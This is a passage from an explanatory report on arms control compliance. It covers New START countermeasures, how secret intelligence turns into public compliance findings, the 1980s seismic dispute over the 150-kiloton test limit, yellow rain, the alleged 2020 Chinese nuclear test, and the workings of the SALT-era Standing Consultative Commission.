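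They were more cautious about the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia had reported 1,549 in its last declaration, in September 2022. Without inspections, the department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022. The Arms Control Association describes this as a concern, not a determination of noncompliance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

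In a letter that month, McCaul (2023), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked the administration whether Russia's conduct amounted to "non-compliance or material breach". The administration kept to "non-compliance", the milder term. An official told the *Wall Street Journal* that both violations were "easily remedied", and the United States did not suspend the treaty.

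Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty, and Moscow gave formal notice a week later. The Russian Foreign Ministry declared that the United States was itself in material breach, accusing it of violating the treaty's numerical limits and of undermining verification with sanctions and travel restrictions. It also argued that the American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia was a fundamental change of circumstances. Even so, it said that Russia would keep to the limits and continue to notify the United States of missile launches.

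The United States denied that it had breached the treaty. It concluded that the suspension had no legal basis, that Russia was still bound, and that each further failure to perform was a new violation. In March it proposed an emergency meeting of the commission, but Russia refused.

### The four American countermeasures

The United States then began to withhold its own performance. It started with the twice-yearly data on its nuclear forces that was due on 1 March 2023. On 1 June it took three more steps:

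- It stopped sending the notifications that the treaty required, including changes in the status of missiles and launchers.
- It stopped facilitating Russian inspections, revoking the inspectors' visas and the clearance for their aircraft.
- It withheld telemetry from its missile launches.

In its 2024 compliance report, the State Department maintained that all four countermeasures met the requirements of notice, proportionality and reversibility. The claim is plausible. Each step matched something that Russia had already stopped doing, and the International Law Commission considers a response more likely to be proportionate when it concerns the same or a closely related obligation. The United States did not change the numerical limits, and it offered to reverse the countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance. It also published overall totals for its forces in May 2023 and kept notifying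 Russia of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

The purpose of the countermeasures is less clear. Officially, they were meant to encourage Russia to comply. But when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the June measures, he also said they would help ensure that Russia did not "receive benefits" from a treaty it refused to follow. The countermeasures did not bring Russia back into the verification system, if that was their aim.

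### Five violations and a concern

The last findings appear in the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024. The department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections, refusing to convene the commission, sending no notifications, providing no updated data, and failing to discuss the exchange of telemetry. All five findings depend on the premise that Russia had no legal right to suspend the treaty.

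On warheads, the department recorded a "serious compliance concern". It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty limits. But Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times.

It is hard to be more exact from a distance, because satellites alone do not show how many warheads each missile carries. Under the treaty, each side declared its totals twice a year. During some inspections, which each side could carry out up to ten times a year, the host also declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at the base, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The total also changed constantly. For example, when a submarine went in for long maintenance and its missiles were removed, their warheads no longer counted. Russia's declared figure was only one below the limit, so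 even a small change could put it over. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in successive reports after the suspension, and that its judgment about a possible small excess rested on national technical means. The department also concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security. A state can therefore break several provisions of a treaty while largely respecting its central limits, and the number of violations in a report is a poor guide to the danger they pose.

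New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a "good idea", but Washington never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. This is a political statement, so if Russia now exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States could accuse it of breaking its word but not of violating New START.

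In March, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, reminded the Senate of his commitment to seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements (DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). Under an agreement with only two parties and no court, enforcement would still depend largely on the means the United States used against Russia.

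### Judging its own conduct

The United States applies the same method to itself, and found itself fully compliant in both its 2024 and 2025 compliance reports. Review groups in the Department of Defense oversee the department's compliance, and several agencies review a case together when another government formally raises a concern. Congress can question officials in hearings, but the accusing government has no part in the decision.

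The department wrote that American activities in 2024 were consistent with New START "subject to the lawful countermeasures" of 2023. This conclusion depends on the findings against Russia. If Russia's suspension of the treaty had been valid, Russia would not have been in breach, and the United States would have lost its main justification for the countermeasures. The department had publicly rejected each of Russia's charges in March 2023, so it recorded no legal doubt about American conduct. It also recorded none about the findings against Russia, despite Moscow's objections.

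Outside inspectors have confirmed part of the American self-assessment. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, and the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction.

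## How intelligence becomes a public finding

Much of the evidence behind a compliance finding is secret. The public text gives the conclusion and some of the reasoning, and readers have to trust the rest. How much trust a finding deserves depends partly on who handles the evidence before publication and on how well earlier findings matched evidence that outsiders obtained themselves.

### From a signal to a sentence

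Suppose a seismic station in Central Asia records a faint tremor near a foreign nuclear test site. The Air Force Technical Applications Center would probably be the first American agency to study it. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the center as the intelligence entity that looks for nuclear explosions. Its officials would estimate where and when the tremor began, and judge whether it looked more like an earthquake, a mining blast or a test. Other agencies might add satellite photographs of tunnelling or an intercepted conversation.

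Their assessment then goes to the U.S. State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. According to the department's 2025 report, the bureau leads the work on compliance but relies on the intelligence agencies for the facts. It also weighs open sources, data from inspections and exchanges, and whatever the accused country has told it. The bureau's own contribution is mostly legal. It decides what the treaty or promise requires and whether the activity the agencies describe is contrary to it.

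Some of the most important evidence has been public. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* gives an example from early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23 missiles. The INF Treaty had required the Soviet Union to destroy all its SS-23s by November 1989. Until the announcement, the United States did not know that there were any in Eastern Europe. Moscow had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. In its next compliance report, in February 1991, the administration found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith.

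Other departments review the bureau's draft, but only the Director of National Intelligence has to agree to it. This requirement makes it harder for the State Department to publish a factual claim that the intelligence agencies reject. It gives much less protection against a doubtful reading of a treaty, because how to read a treaty is not an intelligence question.

Officials must also decide what to publish. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* reproduces, calls for an unclassified report with classified annexes "as appropriate". It requires a detailed summary of what the intelligence agencies have provided on possible noncompliance, including their analysis and conclusions, but allows the administration to put that summary in the annexes. Congressional committees are therefore entitled to an account of the evidence that the administration can withhold from the public.

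Congress has sometimes wanted to hear about violations before the compliance report is finished. Under a 2017 law, the Director of National Intelligence had to notify Congress within 15 days of determining that a Russian missile development, deployment or test was inconsistent with the INF Treaty. Under a 2014 law, the Secretary of Defense must tell the President if the Secretary has substantial reason to suspect a serious violation that the compliance report leaves out.

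Because the Compliance Report's annexes are not public, its public text can be hard to interpret. In April 2025 the State Department wrote that "for the unclassified Compliance Report" it had identified no new issues about other countries' moratoria on nuclear testing. It may have reported some in the annexes, or found none at all. Ten months later, the United States publicly accused China of a nuclear test in 2020.

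### Why the evidence stays out

Governments withhold evidence mainly to protect sources and methods, the means by which they obtain intelligence. If the United States quoted an intercepted telephone call, the callers would stop using that line. A published satellite photograph can show how sharp the satellite's images are, and a detail known to only five people can expose the one who passed it on. Even an account of what the United States failed to detect would help a country planning to cheat.

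Secrecy also makes it easy to publish a weak claim. When the State Department released its full report in 2020, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence* objected that several accusations came with almost no public support. The department wrote that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield, meaning they released energy from a nuclear reaction. In the next sentence, it admitted that it did not know "how many, if any" self-sustaining nuclear experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. It wrote only that it "cannot rule out" Chinese activities inconsistent with China's moratorium on nuclear testing. It left the details of both cases to a classified annex.

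The Federation of American Scientists also thought the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. It accepted that Russia had probably violated the INF Treaty, but objected that readers could not tell a well-founded accusation from a poor one.

They could check one charge because an international organisation had the facts. The department had accused China of blocking data from monitoring stations on Chinese territory. The stations are part of a network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a body in Vienna that is preparing for a global ban on nuclear tests. According to Kimball, a CTBTO spokeswoman explained that the stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, after their testing and certification ended. They resumed in August 2019, after the organisation and the Chinese operators agreed on new contracts. The public accusation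 had left out this ordinary explanation, though China may also have had another motive.

The report's best defence is that people with access to the secret evidence examine it. Members of Congress from both parties can compare the public text with the secret annexes. The United States can also brief allied governments, as it did over Russia's 9M729 missile. An administration that invented a charge would risk exposure by either group. But legislators cannot publish what they read in an annex, so the public cannot tell whether their silence means agreement. An ally's endorsement is more convincing if the ally has collected its own evidence.

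Compliance reports sometimes omit information that is not secret. In 1992 the Senate asked for a special report comparing the military importance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister had helped to frame the request as a member of the Foreign Relations Committee's staff. He calculated that the administration's report gave violations of the INF Treaty twenty times as much space as acts of compliance. The report left out the number of missiles the Soviet Union had eliminated, 1,846, although the committee had already published it.

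### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported a "likely" Soviet violation. Its evidence was largely seismic, and the dispute centred on a simple calculation.

Seismologists relate the magnitude of an explosion, *m*, to its yield in kilotons, *Y*:

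*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*Y*)

The constant *b* determines how fast the magnitude rises with the yield. The constant *a* depends largely on the test site, because some rock transmits seismic waves better than other rock. To estimate an unknown yield, an analyst measures the magnitude and solves the formula for *Y*:

*Y* = 10^((*m* − *a*) / *b*)

Because yield grows exponentially with magnitude, small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. If *b* is 0.75 and the magnitude is 0.2 too high, the analyst will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of 277 kilotons. If the magnitude were 0.2 too low, the same explosion would look like one of 81 kilotons. An error of 0.2 in *a* would have an equally large effect and would distort every estimate from that site in the same direction.

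American analysts knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but not those of Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more seismic energy, so an explosion there registers a smaller magnitude than one of equal yield at Semipalatinsk. Seismologists call this difference the bias between the sites. It appears in two published formulas, John Murphy's for Nevada (1981) and Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine's for Semipalatinsk (1992).

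| Test site | *a* | *b* | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Semipalatinsk | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 would get a yield of about 460 kilotons, three times the legal limit. People in the US government disagreed about how much to correct for the bias, but nobody proposed ignoring it.

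Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, later described how the government handled that argument. The interagency committee split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of a "likely" violation.

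Hafemeister thinks the process was politicised, because an accusation of cheating helped Washington resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete ban on nuclear testing. He worked for one of the departments that lost the vote, so this is one side's account of the motives. But his account of the vote shows that the public wording concealed disagreement with the finding from both the CIA and the department responsible for American nuclear weapons. The President could overrule the CIA then. Today the intelligence chief has to agree to the report, although the President appoints the chief and can dismiss them.

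Scientists outside the intelligence agencies could challenge the finding because they had seismic records too. The geophysicists Jack Evernden, of the US Geological Survey, and Lynn Sykes, of Columbia University, argued for a larger bias, which implied smaller Soviet explosions. In May 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance with the 150-kiloton limit. If a country carries out many tests right at the limit, random error will make about half of them appear to exceed it, so a few high estimates are weak evidence of a violation.

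Better evidence came in September 1988, when the Soviet Union let American scientists measure a test at Semipalatinsk from close by. They used CORRTEX, a method that relies on an electrical cable buried near the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Seismologists could then compare a measured yield with the magnitude that distant stations recorded. Hafemeister writes that these measurements confirmed the larger bias, and that President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. The treaty came into force that year, with a new protocol on verification.

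The 2025 compliance report still had a chapter on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, but the State Department no longer suspected explosions above 150 kilotons. It cited earlier assessments that Russia had carried out nuclear tests since 1996 without the notification the treaty requires. The lack of notification would have prevented the United States from using its rights to verify the tests.

### Yellow rain

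The dispute over the test limit ended because the Soviet Union let American scientists take measurements at its test site. No such measurement was possible for the "yellow rain" accusation. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of fungal poisons, called trichothecene mycotoxins, in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos and Kampuchea had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill or killed them. The administration concluded that the Soviet Union was supplying toxin weapons to its allies, and in 1984 it reported repeated violations of the Biological Weapons Convention.

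In its secret report, the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, which had studied Soviet conduct from 1958 to 1983, called the Soviet transfers of chemical weapons to Vietnamese, Lao and Afghan forces "confirmed". It maintained that the recipients could not have made the mycotoxins themselves and that illegal use had continued until at least March 1983. A partly released copy of the report is available in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *GAC (General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament) Report*.

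The released pages contain a good deal of legal reasoning. The panel found that Soviet use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan did not break the explicit terms of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, because Afghanistan was not a party and Moscow had reserved its rights against non-parties. It considered the transfer of toxins a clear breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. But reviewers blacked out many pages before the report's release in 2006, more than twenty years after the events, citing exemptions for classified information and for material that other laws protect. As a result, readers cannot check most of the facts the panel relied on.

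The physical samples were easier to check because scientists outside the government could examine some of them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. Many of the grains were empty shells, as pollen grains are after a bee has digested them. The spots resembled the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which leave their nests in large numbers and defecate in flight. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in a shower of bee droppings in Thailand. They had not seen or heard the bees overhead, which might explain why villagers associated the spots with passing aircraft.

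The toxin results were also weak. Most of the positive tests came from one university laboratory, while British and US Army laboratories examined many more samples without confirming those results. In 1987 Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson used declassified documents to show that the government's own investigators in Thailand had failed to corroborate many of the refugees' reports. Some witnesses had passed on hearsay, and others changed their accounts when investigators questioned them again.

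US officials replied that the attackers might have added pollen to the poison, and that bees could not explain the deaths. Some later researchers also argued that the bee hypothesis explained the samples but not all the illness, or intelligence that remained secret. These objections leave open the possibility of some chemical attacks, but they give much less support to the original claim, which depended on finding fungal toxins in the yellow material. The United States has never formally withdrawn that claim.

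### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996, and it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and nine of them, including China and the United States, have not.

For years, American reports about Chinese testing were tentative. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably" carried out several tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018, without concluding that any was a banned explosion. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno was far more definite in his speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. He said that China had conducted one nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he gave no evidence. A former senior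 US official told CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, that the information about the 2020 test had been declassified.

DiNanno also said that China had used decoupling to hide its tests. This means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, so that less of its energy passes into the surrounding rock as seismic waves. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, cited by the Arms Control Association, the best recorded result, in a salt dome, made a test look 70 times smaller. In rock such as granite, where China carried out its earlier tests, the expected reduction was a factor of 20 to 40.

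Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, answered DiNanno the same day. He said that the CTBTO's monitoring system had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026). The alleged preparations were for yields in the hundreds of tonnes, so such a test could fall below this level, especially with decoupling.

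China used the statement as its defence. ThePrint reported that China's ambassador at the conference, Shen Jian, had not directly addressed the charge. On 11 February Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, said that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The evidence did not support so strong a claim, because a system that detects only larger explosions cannot show that a smaller one did not occur.

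Washington then released some details. In the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), a transcript of an event on 17 February, Yeaw gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, the magnitude as 2.75 and the station as PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion. He thought it looked nothing like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which charges go off in rapid succession.

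Yeaw did not give a yield. For a magnitude of 2.75, the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 5 tons if the explosion was in close contact with the rock. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the actual yield would be roughly 100 to 200 tons. These figures are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions at another site, but they show that the signal is equally compatible with the kind of test DiNanno described and with a few tons of ordinary explosive.

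### What other seismologists found

Once it had an exact time, the CTBTO (2026) looked again and, in a second statement, also on 17 February, reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and Floyd said that "with this data alone" the organisation could not assess their cause with confidence. Their estimated locations are about 60 kilometres apart. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) puts both more than 100 kilometres from China's former test site at Lop Nur, whereas Yeaw had placed the probable explosion "right near" it. Locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong, so the discrepancy does not refute him, but it means the public data do not link the event to the test site.

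NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal at 9:18 from the region of Lop Nur. The Arms Control Association reports that NORSAR found relatively strong compression waves, which can point to an explosion. An explosion tends to produce strong compression waves because it pushes outward on the rock, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways, tends to produce stronger shear waves. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the observations come from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation.

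*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation* (Kitov, March 2026) reports a search of the CTBTO's records for weaker events. Kitov's method compares new signals with recorded waveforms of past events in the same area and can find events about ten times smaller than standard processing does. He had the date from news reports but did not know the time, so he searched 21 to 23 June. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity, which suggested open-pit mining and other industry.

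Kitov's search shows how common small tremors are in this region. It does not identify the cause of the 9:18 signal, and analysts had not reviewed the 30 automatic detections. He gave both sides some support on decoupling. A cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a test of around one kiloton from seismic stations. But gas from the explosion might escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, and a tunnel would reduce the signal by a factor of only about 5 to 10.

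Later in February, Yeaw took the case to the Conference on Disarmament. He called the event "a probable explosion", based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He also complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site. Shen rejected the accusation and called it a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

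"Probable explosion" is a weaker claim than DiNanno's statement that China had conducted a nuclear test. Seismic waves can suggest an explosion, but they cannot show that it was nuclear. Showing that would require other evidence, such as radioactive gas or secret information from inside the Chinese programme. The United States may have such evidence, but it has not released any. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, published by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM on 17 February 2026, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation.

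### What an international body's data can do

PS23 belongs to the CTBTO's network, which probably made it easier for Yeaw to name the station, since people already knew where it was and what it recorded. Other seismologists could check the data from the same minute, and within two weeks of DiNanno's speech the public knew that a signal existed, roughly how large it was, and how little it proved. By contrast, the argument over the 150-kiloton limit had lasted for years.

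After the CTBTO's second statement, China could no longer treat the organisation's records as proof that nothing had happened, and the United States could not claim that those records alone proved a nuclear test. In another case, no government had made the accusation. Rudaw reported in April 2026 that Floyd had disputed social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

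The CTBTO was drawn into the political argument even though it had its own data. China quoted the statement that supported its position. Yeaw accused the organisation of overstating what its network could detect and of admitting the limits only after DiNanno's speech. Both of Floyd's February statements gave the 500-tonne figure, but each also included a standard background note saying the network's purpose is to ensure that no nuclear explosion goes undetected.

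If the treaty were in force, a member state could request an on-site inspection. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council approved, the organisation's inspectors could search for radioactive gas or signs of a cavity. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so neither can use this procedure against the other. The Arms Control Association has proposed technical talks on voluntary measures at the test sites instead.

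In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration had since been quietly holding talks with China about its nuclear arsenal, amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). Independent research also carries risks. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) cites supporters and a US senator who say that Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China on spying charges since November 2024.

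The United States is also trying to improve its evidence. On 30 September its National Nuclear Security Administration set off an underground chemical explosion to help it detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that Washington alleges in China. The experiment should give analysts a tunnel explosion of known size to compare with suspicious signals. They will still have to correct for the difference between the rock at the test site and at Lop Nur, the same kind of correction that the agencies disagreed about in 1987.

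## How the joint commissions handle compliance questions

The Standing Consultative Commission, which served the ABM Treaty and the other SALT agreements, has left the fullest public record of any joint commission. Much of that record comes from closed testimony in September 1979 by its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the transcript that November, with some passages deleted, as *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), which also reprints the State Department's account of the compliance questions each side had raised. Both men believed in the commission, and the record presents Soviet arguments almost entirely through American summaries.

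### Mandate and procedure

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gave the commission seven tasks. The first was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", so a government could ask about something puzzling without calling it a violation. Each side could volunteer information to reassure the other. The commission also agreed on how to dismantle or destroy surplus weapons, and could discuss unintended interference with national technical means, changes in the strategic situation, amendments to the treaty, and further limits on strategic arms.

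Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy, an executive secretary and as many advisers as it wanted. Graybeal, the first regular American commissioner, had spent fourteen years studying foreign missiles at the CIA. His deputy was a general. The Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, was a general whose deputy was a diplomat. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to protect sources and methods. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year and took turns presiding. Either could call an extra session, and they could write to each other between sessions.

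The commission could act only if both sides agreed, and each commissioner needed instructions from his capital. According to the minutes in the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), the Soviet deputy telephoned Graybeal, the American commissioner, at half past ten on the night of 18 June 1974 to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later, at the Soviet mission, Graybeal's counterpart Ustinov read out a new text on where each side could dismantle its old submarines. Graybeal accepted it after adding two words and confirming that "plants" meant shipyards and that America's Atlantic coast included the Gulf of Mexico. They initialled the documents in the early hours of 19 June and agreed not to tell the press what time they had met, because the odd hour would cause speculation.

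The resulting procedures were far more exact than the agreements themselves. To retire a missile silo, for example, a country had to remove the missiles and launch equipment and take out or destroy the doors. It then had to leave the silo open for six months, giving the other side's satellites time to see it, before filling it with earth. According to Buchheim, implementation work like this took up the "overwhelming preponderance" of the commission's time.

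### One question from start to finish

According to the CIA's fact sheet *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the commission spent its first three sessions mainly on its own rules and the dismantling procedures. It first took up compliance questions in early 1975, at a special session that the United States requested. One of the American questions was about unexplained silos.

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building silos of a different design at several launch sites, which would violate the agreement if the silos were for missiles.

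Washington first had to decide whether to raise a compliance question. An interagency group reviewed the intelligence and set out the options, and the President made the decision. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that deciding what to raise was largely a matter of common sense. A question had to relate to the terms of an agreement. It should not be trivial, expose intelligence sources, or use more intelligence resources than the subject was worth.

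Next, under the commission's rules, each commissioner told the other in advance, when possible, what he intended to raise. Graybeal said a Soviet complaint reached the top of the US government by cable the same day. Judging from the replies he received, American complaints went just as high in Moscow.

The Soviet side explained that the silos were hardened posts for controlling missile launches. The two sides kept discussing the silos through 1975 and 1976 while American intelligence collected more information, and the United States concluded that the explanation was correct. In early 1977 it closed the discussion but kept watching the sites in case it needed to raise the question again. Closing a question meant only that the side that raised it stopped pursuing it. The commission issued no finding that the Soviet Union had complied.

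Some questions ended in an agreed understanding instead. In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a missile defence radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula. The ABM Treaty allowed such a radar there only if Kamchatka was a test range. In 1972 American negotiators had given the Soviet delegation a list of test ranges that omitted Kamchatka, and the delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. The United States did not think the radar mattered militarily but wanted to clarify the record. The two sides agreed in the commission that Kamchatka was a test range and that the Soviet Union had only one other. They also agreed on how the treaty's rules on new ranges worked.

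### Four disputes of the 1970s

Graybeal considered a Soviet air defence radar the most important case. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defence equipment "in an ABM mode", because a country could otherwise turn its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviet Union might have been using it to measure its missile tests precisely, or taking a first step towards upgrading the SA-5. The Soviet side denied testing any air defence radar in an ABM mode and added that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The tracking stopped soon afterwards.

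The United States had helped to supply that defence in April 1972, when it issued its own statement of what "ABM mode" meant, which exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation. Graybeal told the senators that the statement "may have hurt us". The timing suggests that the American complaint had an effect, but the Soviet Union never admitted a breach and may simply have finished its measurements.

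In the second case, the Soviet Union did admit fault. The Interim Agreement let it have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if it retired older launchers. Under the commission's procedures, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle each old land-based launcher, starting when the replacement submarine began sea trials. In early 1976 it fell behind on 41 launchers. Before the United States could raise the matter, the Soviet side acknowledged the delay and promised to finish by 1 June. It also accepted an American demand to begin no more sea trials of replacement submarines until then.

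The State Department reported that the Soviet Union had kept both promises. But at the hearing, the committee's chairman read out a newspaper column by Jack Anderson claiming that the work had continued until October. Part of the officials' reply is missing from the public transcript. Graybeal called the delay the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, meaning a violation of the commission's procedures. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. When Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the treaty, McCrory left that to the lawyers.

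The third dispute was about the size of a missile. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on the dividing line. On the last day of the talks in 1972, the United States announced that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as heavy. The Soviet Union openly disagreed, and in April 1973 it began testing the SS-19, which was larger. The United States raised the matter in early 1975, although the missile had violated only the American statement. The two governments soon moved the question to the SALT II negotiations, where they let the Soviet Union keep the SS-19 and used it to set the upper limit for light missiles. Graybeal advised never relying on a unilateral statement, even if the other side does not object, because silence does not mean agreement.

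The fourth complaint came from Moscow, and Graybeal thought it was the only legitimate one the Soviet side had made. American crews working on Minuteman missile silos had long put up small shelters against the weather. In 1973 they began using much larger ones, of about 250 square metres, which stayed up for between ten days and four weeks. The Soviet side called this deliberate concealment. The United States replied that the shelters were only for protection from the weather. In early 1977, after both sides had confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, it reduced their size by almost half. The Soviet side complained that the smaller shelters still interfered with verification. The United States answered that it had always complied and needed to do nothing more, but in May 1979 it stopped using them as part of a settlement in the SALT II talks.

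The Soviet Union did much the same when the United States complained in 1977 about a large net over a Soviet test silo. It said the Interim Agreement did not apply, then removed the net. In both cases, a government stopped the practice without having to admit it had been wrong.

Buchheim said that the Soviet side insisted on roughly as many complaints against the United States as against itself. One complaint concerned 177 launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had shut down by the end of 1966. Graybeal thought that Moscow raised the issue partly to keep the number of complaints even. Buchheim took it more seriously, acknowledging that some of the launchers were substantially intact and that the United States had not destroyed them as rigorously as the later procedures required.

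### The argument over secrecy

The commission's rules required it to meet in private and to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Buchheim believed this privacy was a large part of why the commission worked. He said Soviet officials would tolerate almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to the same charge in public, as he would have himself. Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders declared it a violation. Privacy did not remove the risk to intelligence sources, however. Graybeal warned that the Soviet side might use the discussions to find out what American intelligence could and could not see.

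The rule was less strict than it looks because, according to Graybeal, the negotiators had made clear that neither commissioner could stop the US government from publishing what it wanted. The Soviet side complained about press reports before the special session of 1975, and again in March 1978, after the Carter administration released its first review of Soviet compliance. The American side replied that it had to keep the public informed.

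Senator Muskie pointed out that people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general assurance that the commission had dealt with it. Senator John Glenn doubted that an administration that had campaigned for a treaty would be willing to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought an unresolved question would eventually undermine the treaty. Six congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached, but they did not receive the minutes of the interagency meetings that discussed which questions to raise, so it was hard for them to know which suspicions an administration had dropped.

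Under Reagan, the attack on secrecy came from inside the government. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Halsted, who had been the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's director of public affairs under Carter, quoted this remark at the end of 1986 in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a defence of the commission. He argued that the commission had resolved every question put to it before Reagan took office, and that Weinberger had since ordered the American commissioner to use it only for accusations. He gave no source for the order. He also recalled a former Soviet delegate calling the commission "a crystal" over lunch and holding out his hand as if something fragile lay on it.

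Both men overstated their case. The commission did not resolve the SS-19 dispute, which the governments moved to other negotiations. But the Soviet side answered American questions in the commission, and it admitted the late dismantling before anyone had accused it.

### The red section on the RS-24

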